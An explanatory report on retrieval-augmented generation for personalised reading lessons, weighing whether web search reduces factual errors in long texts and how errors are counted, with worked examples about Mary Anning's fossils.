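# Retrieval-augmented generation for personalised educational content, and whether retrieval reduces hallucination in long text

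## What retrieval-augmented generation is and what counts as a hallucination

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents relevant to a request, and a language model then writes a response with the text of those documents in its input. Chatbots that search the web before answering use RAG, as do some tools for drafting teaching material. Suppose a teacher wants a 500-word reading passage about fossils for a nine-year-old who lives on the Dorset coast of England. The software runs a few web searches and passes the pages it collects to the model with the teacher's instructions, and the model writes a passage for that child.

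Developers add the search step largely because they hope it will make the output more accurate. Language models sometimes produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. A model with a good source in its input should produce fewer of them. It is hard to establish whether this holds over a whole lesson, partly because "hallucination" has two meanings, and when a model works from documents, a statement can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other.

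### Parametric knowledge and retrieved text

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to calculate the probability of every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the procedure again. Training adjusts the parameters until the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text reasonably well. Through training, the parameters also come to hold facts that nobody entered individually. For example, a model that gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" can, in effect, state the capital of France. What a model can state from its training alone is its parametric knowledge.

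Recent models hold a great deal of factual knowledge in their parameters. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. They gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether the model could complete it, which shows that the parameters hold the fact. They also asked ordinary questions in two phrasings and in both directions, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. By the completion test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 held 95–98% of the facts. Yet they failed on 26–34% of the facts when they had to answer the ordinary questions immediately, and on 11–12% when they could reason first. When a strong model writes a false sentence, its parameters may well hold the correct fact.

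Adding documents to the prompt changes the model's input but not its parameters. If a page in the input dates an event to "December 1823", the model becomes much more likely to generate "1823" when it gives the year of that event. It can still generate a different year, though, and the knowledge stored in its parameters continues to influence every token, including those that state facts that aren't in any of the pages.

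The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, trained a retriever to find the passages closest in meaning to a request, and joined each passage to the request in the input of BART, a language model with 400 million parameters. In one version of the system, the probability of an output *y* for a request *x* is approximately

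p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the handful of passages *z* that the retriever ranks highest. Here p(z | x) is the weight that the retriever gives to a passage, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that BART writes *y* when its input contains both the request and that passage.

Human raters compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, one written by RAG and one by plain BART. They judged the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the BART clue more factual in 7.1%. Another test shows how closely a RAG system's answers can follow its documents. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the system correctly named 70% of the people who held a set of political offices that year, but only 4% of those who held them in 2018. When Lewis and colleagues swapped in a 2018 copy, without retraining the system, it correctly named 68% of the 2018 office-holders. The system still used parametric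 knowledge, however. In one set of questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

A year later, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to dialogue in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. Annotators read 100 replies from each system and marked whether each contained factual errors. Plain BART had errors in 68.2% of its replies, while versions with retrieval had them in 7.9% to 21.5%, depending on the design. The best design's error rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8% when it received 25 passages instead of 5. The effect of retrieval is large, but the annotators were researchers from the same laboratory, the replies were short conversational turns, and BART was a tiny model by current standards, with little knowledge stored in its parameters.

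That last point matters for anyone quoting the 2021 figures today. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that the GPT-5 family has an error rate of around 1% without browsing on LongFact, a set of requests for long answers about mostly well-documented topics. Retrieval has very little left to correct on material of that kind.

The technique has become simpler to set up and much more widespread. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the record of a September 2025 research seminar by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues, lists the first public products that replaced a page of links with a written answer and references: You Chat, Neeva AI, then Bing Chat, Bard, Perplexity and Ernie. Most systems now skip the joint training that Lewis and colleagues used and just place the retrieved text in the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues,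 2024) classes this use of the prompt as one of four ways to fuse retrieved material with a model. In web-search agents, the model also writes its own queries, reads the results and may search again before it drafts anything.

### Factuality and groundedness

In the early literature, a hallucination was a failure to stick to a source. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, write that in machine translation the word meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated, and that in summarisation it later covered anything the document did not support, even if it was true. Once people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document, the word came to mean something closer to "false". Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that is given a text saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the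 model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation might call that answer a hallucination, while one who works on general question answering might call it correct.

Factuality is whether a statement is true of the world. Groundedness is whether the documents that the model received support it, whether or not the statement is true. For example, the fossil lesson includes the sentence "Mary Anning uncovered the first complete plesiosaur skeleton in 1823." The year is right, and the table shows four ways the sentence could come about.

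| What the retrieved page gives as the year | What the lesson gives | Factuality | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1823 | 1823 | true | supported |
| no year | 1823 | true | unsupported |
| 1832, a misprint | 1832 | false | supported |
| no year | 1832 | false | unsupported |

If a retrieved page misprints a year, a lesson that copies it passes a test of groundedness but teaches the child the wrong date. The lesson would fail that test if it gave the correct year from the model's parametric knowledge, even though this would do the child no harm. Retrieval makes the copied error possible, since the model might have got the year right without the page.

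Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally define the two standards in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under the faithfulness standard, an answer is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the reference text does not support. Under the factual standard, it is a hallucination if at least one claim contradicts the reference text or is specific and untrue. Adding a true detail missing from the reference therefore makes an answer a hallucination under the faithfulness standard but not under the factual one. When Valjakka and colleagues compared automatic graders with human labels on 900 answers, graders that followed the faithfulness standard tended to mark correct elaborations as errors.

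Their factual standard counts any contradiction of *R* as an error. This is reasonable when *R* is a vetted answer key, but it causes a problem in web search, where *R* could be the page with the misprint. A model that overrides that page and writes 1823 would then be marked wrong. Liu and colleagues would handle this by requiring every evaluation to state which source counts as the truth and which takes precedence in a conflict.

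The surveys use other terms for similar ideas. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, call a statement that contradicts the source an intrinsic hallucination and one that goes beyond it an extrinsic hallucination, and they note that extrinsic hallucinations can be accurate. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the overlap between such schemes as a sign that the field has not yet agreed on its categories.

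Fan and colleagues define hallucination purely as a lack of groundedness. On their test of 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated at a rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. Outside the programming tasks, a claim counted as hallucinated if the cited work was wrong or did not contain what the model attributed to it. A model without search has to produce its citations from parametric knowledge, so a true statement with a garbled reference counts against it. The lower rate therefore does not necessarily mean that search halved the number of falsehoods. The result is good evidence that search improves citation, but it is less clear how much search improves truth, which is what the child reading about Mary Anning needs.

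### Rare facts, long texts and readers who cannot check

A long-tail fact is one that appears rarely in training text, such as a detail about a little-known person or place. The "long tail" is the vast number of facts that appear only once or twice, while a few appear constantly. Outsiders can rarely count how often a fact occurs in a commercial model's training data, so they use substitutes. Calderon and colleagues rank Wikipedia pages by page views. For questions about scientific papers, Fan and colleagues treat papers with 5 to 30 citations as niche and papers with more than 1,000 as well known.

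Strong models still have more trouble with rare facts, but more because they fail to recall them than because they never learned them. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro held 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it held, it could directly recall 84.6% in the popular group and 63.3% in the rare one. These figures don't cover facts too obscure for Wikipedia, such as the history of a village quarry described only on two pages of a parish website. Personalised lessons are more likely to need such facts, because a passage written around a child's own town or favourite minor-league goalkeeper requires details that a general textbook would leave out.

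Lessons are also long-form text, which runs to several sentences or more and makes many separate claims, unlike a short answer that gives one name or date. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) note in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* that most methods for estimating a model's confidence were developed for short answers and work poorly on long ones, where a reader also needs to know which part is doubtful. Long answers can also be less accurate. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) put the same questions to 16 models, without search, both singly and in groups of five. Nearly all the models did better on the single questions. In the grouped answers, accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact requested to 30% on the fifth, and a run of mistakes made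 another mistake more likely. The models were small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, so the drop may be a different size in the systems that schools would use now.

Even a very accurate model is likely to make a mistake somewhere in a long passage. The Mary Anning sentence alone makes four claims: that she found a plesiosaur skeleton, that it was complete, that nobody had found a complete one before, and that the year was 1823. A 500-word passage can easily make 50 such claims. If each has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the whole passage is free of error is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. That chance would be somewhat higher if errors cluster, but a teacher who hands out such passages every day should still expect mistakes.

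Someone would then have to catch these errors, and checking is slow. When Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduates to extract and verify the claims in ten model answers about research papers, a little over 120 claims, the job took around ten hours. That effort is easier to justify for a textbook with thousands of readers than for a passage made for one child, which nobody else may read.

Learners are badly placed to check for errors. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and planted factual errors in some of its answers. The 177 participants had an online textbook, access to search engines, a button for reporting problems and a small cash bonus for using it. They had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted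 Teachers?* (2025). Participants who saw the errors got 25–30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who did not. The researchers planted errors on the same topic as the practice problems, so a wrong date in a reading passage would presumably do less damage. But the participants were college students and other adults, and they had more help than a nine-year-old usually has.

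People have difficulty spotting errors in subjects they don't already understand. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), computer engineering students mostly reported hallucinations in coding and technical topics, probably because those were the topics where they could notice them. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of generated feedback on statistics exams, found some errors that students could catch, such as birds and fishes the model had added to a question about dogs and cats. It also found well-worded but wrong explanations, which are more worrying because a student still learning the concept has little reason to doubt them.

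### The question

To test whether retrieval reduces hallucination, the same model has to write a lesson from the same request twice, once from parametric knowledge alone and once with search, so that the false claims in each version can be compared. If the models differ, a newer one with search may beat an older one without it for unrelated reasons. The comparison has to include the number of false claims as well as their share, because retrieved pages tend to add detail, and a lesson with 80 claims of which 3% are false contains slightly more false claims than one with 40 claims of which 5% are false.

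Whether retrieval reduces hallucination probably depends on how well known the facts are. Current models are nearly always right about famous facts, and a web page with errors can only make their answers worse. There is far more room for improvement on long-tail facts, but only if some page records the fact correctly, the search finds that page, and the model uses it. Facts that are rare in training text are often rare on the web too, so search may be least likely to find a good source for the lessons that most need one.

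## How a lesson is drafted from web search, step by step

Software that drafts a lesson from the web starts with a description of the learner and a learning goal. It writes search queries, runs them, picks pages, splits them into passages, ranks the passages and puts the best ones into a prompt. A model then drafts the text with citations, the software checks the reading level and the facts, and a teacher approves the result. Many systems skip some of these steps, and web-search agents run several of them in a loop. Errors in one step tend to carry into later ones, because each step works mostly with the output of earlier ones.

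### The learner profile and the search queries

A profile can come from the teacher or from the learner's behaviour. In *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026), a study of personalised maths problems for middle schools, researchers gave teachers an interview script and a survey for collecting students' interests. The teachers then used ChatGPT to rewrite problems around topics such as sport or food. *LLMersion* (2026) describes a language-learning program for home computers that chooses topics based on the learner's ratings or, if there are none, on which texts the learner finished. It also favours texts that reuse words the learner has saved. The learning goal usually comes from the teacher. *An Adaptable Client-Server Architecture for Generating Educational Content using Large Language Models* (2025) describes software, built at Athabasca University in Canada, that adds the instructor's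 chosen course, unit and learning objective to the prompt.

For the fossil passage, the profile might record that the child is nine, reads at about US grade 4, lives near Lyme Regis and loves dinosaurs. The love of dinosaurs could distort the facts. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studied factual questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong once its prompt includes the user's history. A model writing for a dinosaur fan might similarly call an ichthyosaur a dinosaur, although ichthyosaurs were a separate group of marine reptiles. Sun and colleagues also ran a simulation in which larger models taught small models facts they had not known. Learners with a personalised teacher ended up 10.5% less accurate on average. Real children may respond differently, and a four-line profile influences a model less than a long chat history does. It still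 seems wise to use the profile for choosing topics, vocabulary and examples, and to keep it out of any step that settles a fact.

The simplest query is the teacher's request, sent unchanged. A model can instead break the request into several queries, such as "Mary Anning plesiosaur 1823" and "fossils Charmouth beach". A badly worded query can introduce an error. The query "first dinosaur Mary Anning found" assumes that she found one, and the pages that match it best may be those that make the same mistake. Vague requests cause problems too. *TeachMateGPT* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes science test questions in Bangla for Class 8 teachers in Bangladesh. If the teacher's topic is unclear, the system asks for clarification before it searches.

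### Open web or curriculum library

The queries go to a search service, which returns a ranked list of pages, often with extracts. Developers have to decide what the service may search. The open web includes museum sites and the parish website with the history of the village quarry, but also tourist blogs and fossil shops, so the software needs some way to select pages. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, a Stanford system called STORM that writes Wikipedia-style articles. STORM discards pages that fail a set of rules derived from Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources.

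Rules of this kind filter by source rather than by statement, so they let through a museum page with a misprinted date and, if strict, may exclude the parish website that has the only account of the quarry. A lesson can also pick up the tone of its sources. Seven of the ten experienced Wikipedia editors who reviewed STORM's output commented that the articles sounded "emotional" or "unneutral", which Shao and colleagues attribute to the web sources.

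The alternative to web search is a library that a school or teacher has approved. TeachMateGPT draws only on the official 156-page Class 8 science textbook. The system in *Small Models, Big Support* (Reza, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) lets teachers choose textbook chapters by name and upload sample exercises. The practice-problem generator in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches lecture slides and past problems. Using a library keeps the lesson within the syllabus and in terms the class already knows. The teacher can also check the lesson more easily, since they probably own the book.

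Retrieving only from a textbook limits what a lesson can cover. A national science textbook has nothing on one child's local beach, and a model that receives no useful passage may fill the gap with what it learned in training. TeachMateGPT tries to prevent this by listing the concepts in a request, calculating what share of them appears in the retrieved text, and refusing to draft if the share is too low. In tests, it refused 12.5% of requests, but Faria and colleagues did not measure how many of those refusals were justified. Some may have resulted from scanning errors in the textbook or a teacher's choice of synonym. The index also keeps only text, so the system cannot write questions about the circuit diagrams that are standard in Bangladeshi exams.

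For a test on a set syllabus, refusing is probably the right default, since the teacher loses a few minutes and the class avoids a false question. A personalised passage is harder because the gate would block the local details that make it personal. One compromise is to take the science from the library and only the local details from the web, and to mark those details for the teacher to check.

### One search or many

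A program can search once and then draft, which may be enough for a short passage on one topic. For a longer text, a single search tends to miss detail, so the program can write an outline and search again for each section heading. It can also use the results to generate follow-up questions and search for the answers, as STORM does.

STORM first looks up Wikipedia articles on related topics. The model uses their tables of contents to propose five perspectives on the subject, and the software adds a sixth that covers basic facts. For an article about an Olympic opening ceremony, one perspective might be that of an event planner, who would ask about transport and budgets. For each perspective, the model plays a writer who interviews an expert for up to five rounds. The same model plays the expert, turning each question into search queries and answering from the pages that pass the filter. The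 writer's next question depends on the last answer, so the interview can reach details that nobody would have thought to search for at the start. The model then drafts an outline from what it learned in training, revises it using the interviews, and writes each section from the collected pages that best match its headings.

Shao and colleagues compared this with simpler methods on 100 recent Wikipedia topics. They measured entity recall, the share of the people, places and other named things in the human-written article that also appear in the generated one.

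| Method | What it searches for | Entity recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | nothing | 5.1% |
| One search | the topic | 7.6% |
| Outline first | the topic, then each section title | 12.6% |
| STORM | questions from simulated interviews | 14.1% |

Searching by section title brought most of the improvement, and the interviews added a little more. Without its outline stage, STORM's recall dropped to 7.4%, about the same as a single search. For a lesson of a few pages, an outline with one search per section may therefore be the best trade-off between recall and effort.

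However, entity recall measures coverage, and a fuller article can contain just as many errors. The Wikipedia editors compared 20 STORM articles with 20 from the outline-first method, with two editors judging each pair. They preferred STORM in 26 of 40 judgements but rated the two methods about equally verifiable, giving STORM 3.80 and the outline-first method 3.85 on a seven-point scale. These results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

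Repeated searching also produces a lot of text. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research summaries, ran STORM with three perspectives, three rounds of questions, up to three queries per round and 15 results per query. A single text could therefore involve up to 27 queries and 405 results, far more than a model needs for any one paragraph.

### From pages to a cited draft

The software then splits the pages into passages, often called chunks, and ranks them by how well they match the request. Chunks that are too long include a lot of irrelevant text, while those that are too short separate the useful sentence from its context. For example, a web page might describe Mary Anning's plesiosaur in one paragraph and begin the next with "She found it in 1823." If the software splits the page between the two paragraphs, the second chunk doesn't identify "she" or "it", and a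 model could attach the year to a different fossil. TeachMateGPT reduces this risk by storing the textbook in chunks of three sizes, based on its chapters and lessons, and linking each chunk to its neighbours so the software can fetch the surrounding text.

There are two common ways to rank passages. Dense retrieval converts the request and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looks for the closest match. It can connect "sea reptile" with "ichthyosaur" even though the words differ. Lexical retrieval looks for the same words, which works better for exact names and technical terms. TeachMateGPT uses both and combines their rankings with the formula

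Score(c) = Σ w_r / (k + rank_r(c))

where rank_r(c) is the position of passage *c* in the ranking from method *r*, w_r is the weight of that method and *k* is a constant. With equal weights of 1 and *k* = 60, a passage that both methods rank third scores 2/63, or about 0.0317. A passage that one method ranks first and the other tenth scores 1/61 + 1/70, or about 0.0307, and comes out slightly behind. The formula rewards agreement between the methods. When TeachMateGPT used dense retrieval alone, it refused 31.3% of requests instead of 12.5%, so word matching evidently found passages that the other method missed. A high score still only means that a passage is relevant. The page with the misprint could easily rank first.

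The program then assembles the prompt from the learning goal, the reading level, the chosen passages and the writing instructions. Most systems use a fixed template. The Athabasca developers put the teaching rules into theirs, so instructors only have to supply the learning objectives. Leaving information out of the template can cause errors later. If it omits page addresses, for example, the model can only guess them when it cites a page. Adding more passages can also make the output worse, as Shuster and colleagues found with their chatbot in 2021.

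As it drafts, the model selects facts, paraphrases them and attaches a citation to each. Using a small language model as a judge, Shao and colleagues found that the cited pages supported 84.8% of the sentences in STORM's articles. Most of the unsupported sentences contained a faulty inference or an inaccurate paraphrase, and few were entirely invented. The drafting model can also add knowledge from its training, so a citation may support only part of a sentence.

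The Wikipedia editors noticed a subtler problem, in which an article links two unrelated facts. Shao and colleagues traced many of the low verifiability scores to such links. Personalised lessons seem especially prone to this, since the teacher has asked the model to connect the subject with the child's life. If one page describes Anning's finds at Lyme Regis and another describes the child's village a few miles away, the draft may say she collected fossils in the village, even though each page supports only part of that claim.

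### The readability check

Many programs measure reading level with the Flesch-Kincaid grade level (FKGL), which Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) published in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* for the US Navy. They gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test and passages from Navy training manuals with every fifth word missing. A passage received the grade at which half the readers could fill in at least 35% of the gaps. The researchers then looked for the formula that best predicted those grades and arrived at

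FKGL = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A passage with 120 words, 8 sentences and 168 syllables averages 15 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word, so its score is 5.85 + 16.52 − 15.59 = 6.78. If technical terms from the model's sources raise the count to 180 syllables, while the number of words and sentences stays the same, the average becomes 1.5 syllables per word and the score rises to 7.96. Replacing "beast" with "ichthyosaur" four times would add those 12 syllables.

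The second version may not really be a grade harder. Kincaid and colleagues considered readability formulas accurate only to within one grade, and they expected repeated technical words to push a score above the difficulty readers experience. A child who learns "ichthyosaur" in the first paragraph does not have to relearn it in the third. The formula also does not measure how hard the ideas are. In *Classroom AI*, Oh, Whang and colleagues (2026) trained separate versions of a model for six school levels and asked adults to rate the answers. One participant praised an explanation of a computer networking concept as clear but gave it the lowest mark for young children, who would struggle with the concept itself.

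Asking for a grade level in the prompt does not work reliably. Oh and colleagues report that models write above the requested level even when the prompt specifies third graders, and that their specially trained models hit the target 36 percentage points more often than prompting did. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, found that the three commercial models they tested, including GPT-5-mini, wrote too simply for the two easiest levels and far too densely for the rest. A single prompt produced text in the right band 21–32% of the time.

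Measuring the draft's readability and then editing it works much better. In the system that Zhou and colleagues built, ordinary code averages the scores from four readability formulas, including FKGL. If the average is outside the target band, a model replaces words or restructures sentences, and the code keeps an edit only if it brings the score closer to the target and preserves enough of the original content. After fewer than two rounds on average, 92.5–98.8% of passages were in the band. Zhou and colleagues point out that because the system edits until the score is right, this result shows that it can control the score, not that people find the text easier. Their lowest band covers grades 6 to 8, which is too hard for most nine-year-olds.

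Making a text simpler can make it less accurate. In *RephQA* (2025), models asked to answer public-health questions at a grade 6 reading level often missed that level or dropped qualifiers, which can turn a statement about what usually happens into a rule. Models can also add unsupported material. In an example from *Translate or Simplify First* (2026), a model rewriting a text about monitoring a baby's heartbeat added an unsupported sentence about when the mother has the test. In *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adapts texts to the standard European levels for language learners, rewrites drifted further from the original meaning as the target level fell, most noticeably for scientific texts.

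The content check that Zhou and colleagues use covers only part of this risk. It compares the edited text with the original and scores how well the edit preserves names (weighted 45%), numbers (35%) and keywords (20%). If an edit changes "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent", the text still passes because every name and number is still there. A program should therefore check facts after it adjusts the reading level, because an earlier check would miss any errors that the simplification introduces.

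### The fact check and the teacher's review

A fact check can compare the draft with the passages already in the prompt or run a new search. The comparison takes little compute but tests only whether the passages support the draft, so a year misprinted in a passage would go unnoticed. A new search may find a page with the correct year, but it may also find a site that copied the misprint.

Developers must also decide what to do with a sentence that fails a check. Some systems have a model rewrite it, and the report's later section on correction covers how well this works. TeachMateGPT leaves the text unchanged. A verifying model scores each test question for support from the textbook, relevance and risk of hallucination, and shows the teacher the weakest questions first. Faria and colleagues report that the system's faithfulness score drops from 0.96 to 0.79 without the verifier. Because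 the verifier changes no text, this drop is surprising unless flagged questions were removed before scoring.

The teacher's review is the last chance to catch an error, and personalisation makes it much longer. If each of 30 children gets a different passage with 50 claims, the teacher has 1,500 claims to check. The postgraduates who checked research answers for Fan and colleagues needed about five minutes per claim. Even at 30 seconds per claim, the teacher would need more than 12 hours. In practice, a teacher can check only selected sentences, such as those that contain local details or that the fact checker flagged, and needs to see the source passage beside each one.

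The reviewer's expertise also matters. In *One-Topic-Doesn't-Fit-All* (2025), a model rewrote English reading tests around students' interests, and a certified English teacher in South Korea checked the results and edited some passages so that the questions still had answers. A language teacher is qualified to make those edits, but may not know whether a new passage about marine biology is true.

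### A published system: Kim and Maciag

Kim and Maciag (2026), in *Combining Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation with LLMs for Reading Content Recommendations*, built a short version of this pipeline at Warsaw University of Technology. It has four modules:

- The Input module takes a question and a target FKGL score.
- The RAG module sends the question to Tavily, a web search service for AI applications.
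- The Generation module gives the question, the target and the retrieved information to a language model, which writes the reading passage.
- The Judging module uses another model, GPT-4.1, to grade the passage, and compares its FKGL score with the target.

The only personal information the system has is the reader's question and grade. It searches the open web once. If a draft doesn't match the reader's grade level, the system neither corrects it nor passes it to a teacher.

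The researchers tested Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with three styles of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, a few-shot prompt includes sample questions and answers, and a chain-of-thought prompt lists reasoning steps for the model to follow. The test set was 30 items from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches that can usually be answered from Wikipedia pages. One item was the question of how many breeds of pig there are in the UK, with a target of grade 7.

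The system had little control over reading level. About 10% of the passages matched the target grade exactly, after rounding the score down, and nearly half were within two grades. The targets ranged from grade 2 to grade 12. If they were spread evenly, a program that always wrote at grade 8 would do about as well, matching the target exactly 9% of the time and coming within two grades 45% of the time. Kim and Maciag suggest that necessary technical terms from the sources raise the score, as in the ichthyosaur example. That is plausible, but they measured reading level only with search switched on, so we can't tell from their experiment whether retrieval made the passages harder.

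The main result is that groundedness rose by 26 to 35 percentage points when the system used search, with a gain of 31 points for each of the three models. Search also largely removed the larger model's lead. Kim and Maciag conclude that retrieval was "effectively reducing model hallucinations" and that hallucinations come mainly from missing context.

The measure cannot support that conclusion. The judge, GPT-4.1, had to confirm that at least one retrieved fact was linked to the passage, that the retrieved facts logically supported the passage, and that the passage contradicted none of them. A passage written without search has no retrieved facts, and Kim and Maciag do not explain what the judge compared it with. If the judge had nothing to compare it with, the passage could not meet the first criterion, however accurate it was. If the judge used the pages from the search version, the passage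 lost credit for true statements that were not on those pages. In both cases, the score would rise with search even if the number of false statements stayed the same.

The criteria can also be too lenient on passages written with search. A passage meets the first criterion if it links to one retrieved fact, and a judge that gives one verdict on a whole passage may miss a single wrong date. Errors copied from a retrieved page also pass. The paper leaves unclear how much text the models received, because its examples of retrieved information are links to web pages, and a link alone would give a model almost no facts.

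Retrieval may well have made these passages more accurate, since the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026 and had a lot to gain, and Wikipedia covers most of the questions well. That good coverage limits what the test can show about lessons built on long-tail facts. The experiment shows that the models used the material they received, but nobody counted the false claims in either version.

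## How factual errors in long text are counted

The standard way to count false claims in a long text is to split it into atomic claims, look for evidence about each one, label each true, false or unverifiable, and report the share that is wrong. Software now does most of this work. Researchers still have to choose what counts as a claim, which evidence to trust and how to treat claims that nobody can confirm, and these choices can change the error rate by tens of percentage points.

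### From FActScore to VeriFact

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern with biographies. They asked three AI systems to write about 183 people and hired freelancers to check the results against English Wikipedia. Judging whole sentences would have been too crude, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A model therefore split each biography into statements with one piece of information each, one group of annotators corrected the list, and another looked up every statement. If a text *y* contains N(y) claims and the source supports S(y) of them, its factual precision is

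P(y) = S(y) / N(y)

A model's FActScore is the average of P(y) over the requests it answers. Requests it declines don't count, so a model can raise its score by declining questions about obscure people.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and prompts a language model to classify the claim as true or false. The method assumes that checking a claim against the source leaves no room for dispute, that the source's pages never conflict, and that all claims matter equally, so a wrong day of the month lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages but not for lessons about a child's own village.

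LongFact is a set of 2,280 requests on 38 topics, written by GPT-4 in 2024. Its checker, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), uses the whole web as evidence. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a language model splits the answer into facts, searches the web for each one and judges it from the results. SAFE also rewrites claims so that they make sense alone, whereas FActScore could extract "His notable film credits include The Game" without recording whose credits they were.

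Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE still extracted too many claims. SAFE broke one sentence about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, including "Longwood House is a place." It also extracted opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number." Their method, VeriScore, keeps only verifiable claims about events or states, and it uses neighbouring sentences to work out what each pronoun refers to. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

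Splitting a text into claims can also remove essential context. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite an answer about what would happen to the price of gold if nobody wanted gold jewellery. SAFE extracted the claim that the price could fall by 20–50% or more, but left out the condition. About 13% of the 451 claims they examined were incomplete. VeriFact uses three language models to find such claims, then adds the missing context and any causal links lost in splitting. When annotators completed claims by hand, the verdict changed for 24.9% of those claims. Many claims previously judged supported no longer were, so careless splitting makes a text look more accurate than it is.

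More recent work has mostly tried to make checking faster. *VeriFastScore* (2025), for example, is a faster version of VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses the original, with GPT-5 as the judge.

### One passage, three scores

Suppose a model receives two pages, a museum's short biography of Mary Anning and a tourist guide. The museum page gives no date for her plesiosaur, and the guide misprints it as 1832. The model writes:

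"Mary Anning lived in Lyme Regis and collected fossils. Her father, a cabinetmaker, sold fossils to tourists. In 1832 she uncovered the first complete plesiosaur skeleton. Her dog, Tray, died in a landslide, and Anning herself died in 1847."

It cites the museum for the first two sentences, the guide for the third and nothing for the fourth.

| Claim | True? | On either page? | On the cited page? |
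|---|---|---|---|
| Anning lived in Lyme Regis | yes | yes | yes |
| She collected fossils | yes | yes | yes |
| Her father was a cabinetmaker | yes | yes | yes |
| He sold fossils to tourists | yes | yes | yes |
| She uncovered a plesiosaur skeleton | yes | yes | yes |
| It was the first complete one | yes | yes, the museum's | no |
| She uncovered it in 1832 | no | yes, the guide | yes |
| She had a dog called Tray | yes | yes, the museum's | no citation |
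| The dog died in a landslide | yes | no | no citation |
| Anning died in 1847 | yes | no | no citation |
| **Score** | **9/10** | **8/10** | **6/10** |

The passage scores 90% for factuality, 80% for groundedness and 60% for citation support. If the model had written the correct 1823 instead of copying the guide's misprint, factuality would have risen to 100%, but groundedness would have fallen to 70% and citation support to 50%. Tuning the system for groundedness would therefore train it to keep the misprint.

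The claim-level error rate for this passage is 10%. Under the response-level error rate, the whole passage counts as wrong because it contains at least one error. A teacher deciding whether to hand it out may care more about the response-level rate, but that rate is the same for a passage with one wrong date as for a passage full of errors.

### Rewarding a text for including enough

Precision alone favours short texts. A model that wrote only the first sentence about Anning would score 100%. To correct for this, SAFE introduced a score called F1@K, which combines precision with a form of recall, the share of the expected facts that the text supplies. With S(y) again as the number of supported claims,

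R(y) = min(S(y) / K, 1)

F1@K(y) = 2 · P(y) · R(y) / (P(y) + R(y))

and the score is 0 if no claim has support. K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in all the models' answers to the same type of request.

With K = 20, the Anning passage has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 0.45 and an F1@K of 0.60. Its first sentence alone would have a precision of 1 but an F1@K of only 0.18. A longer passage with 20 claims, 16 of them true, would score 0.80, even though it contains four false claims and the original contains one. That may be acceptable for a research assistant, but a nine-year-old needs a passage of a certain length with as few mistakes as possible. F1@K could therefore favour search simply because retrieved pages supply more detail.

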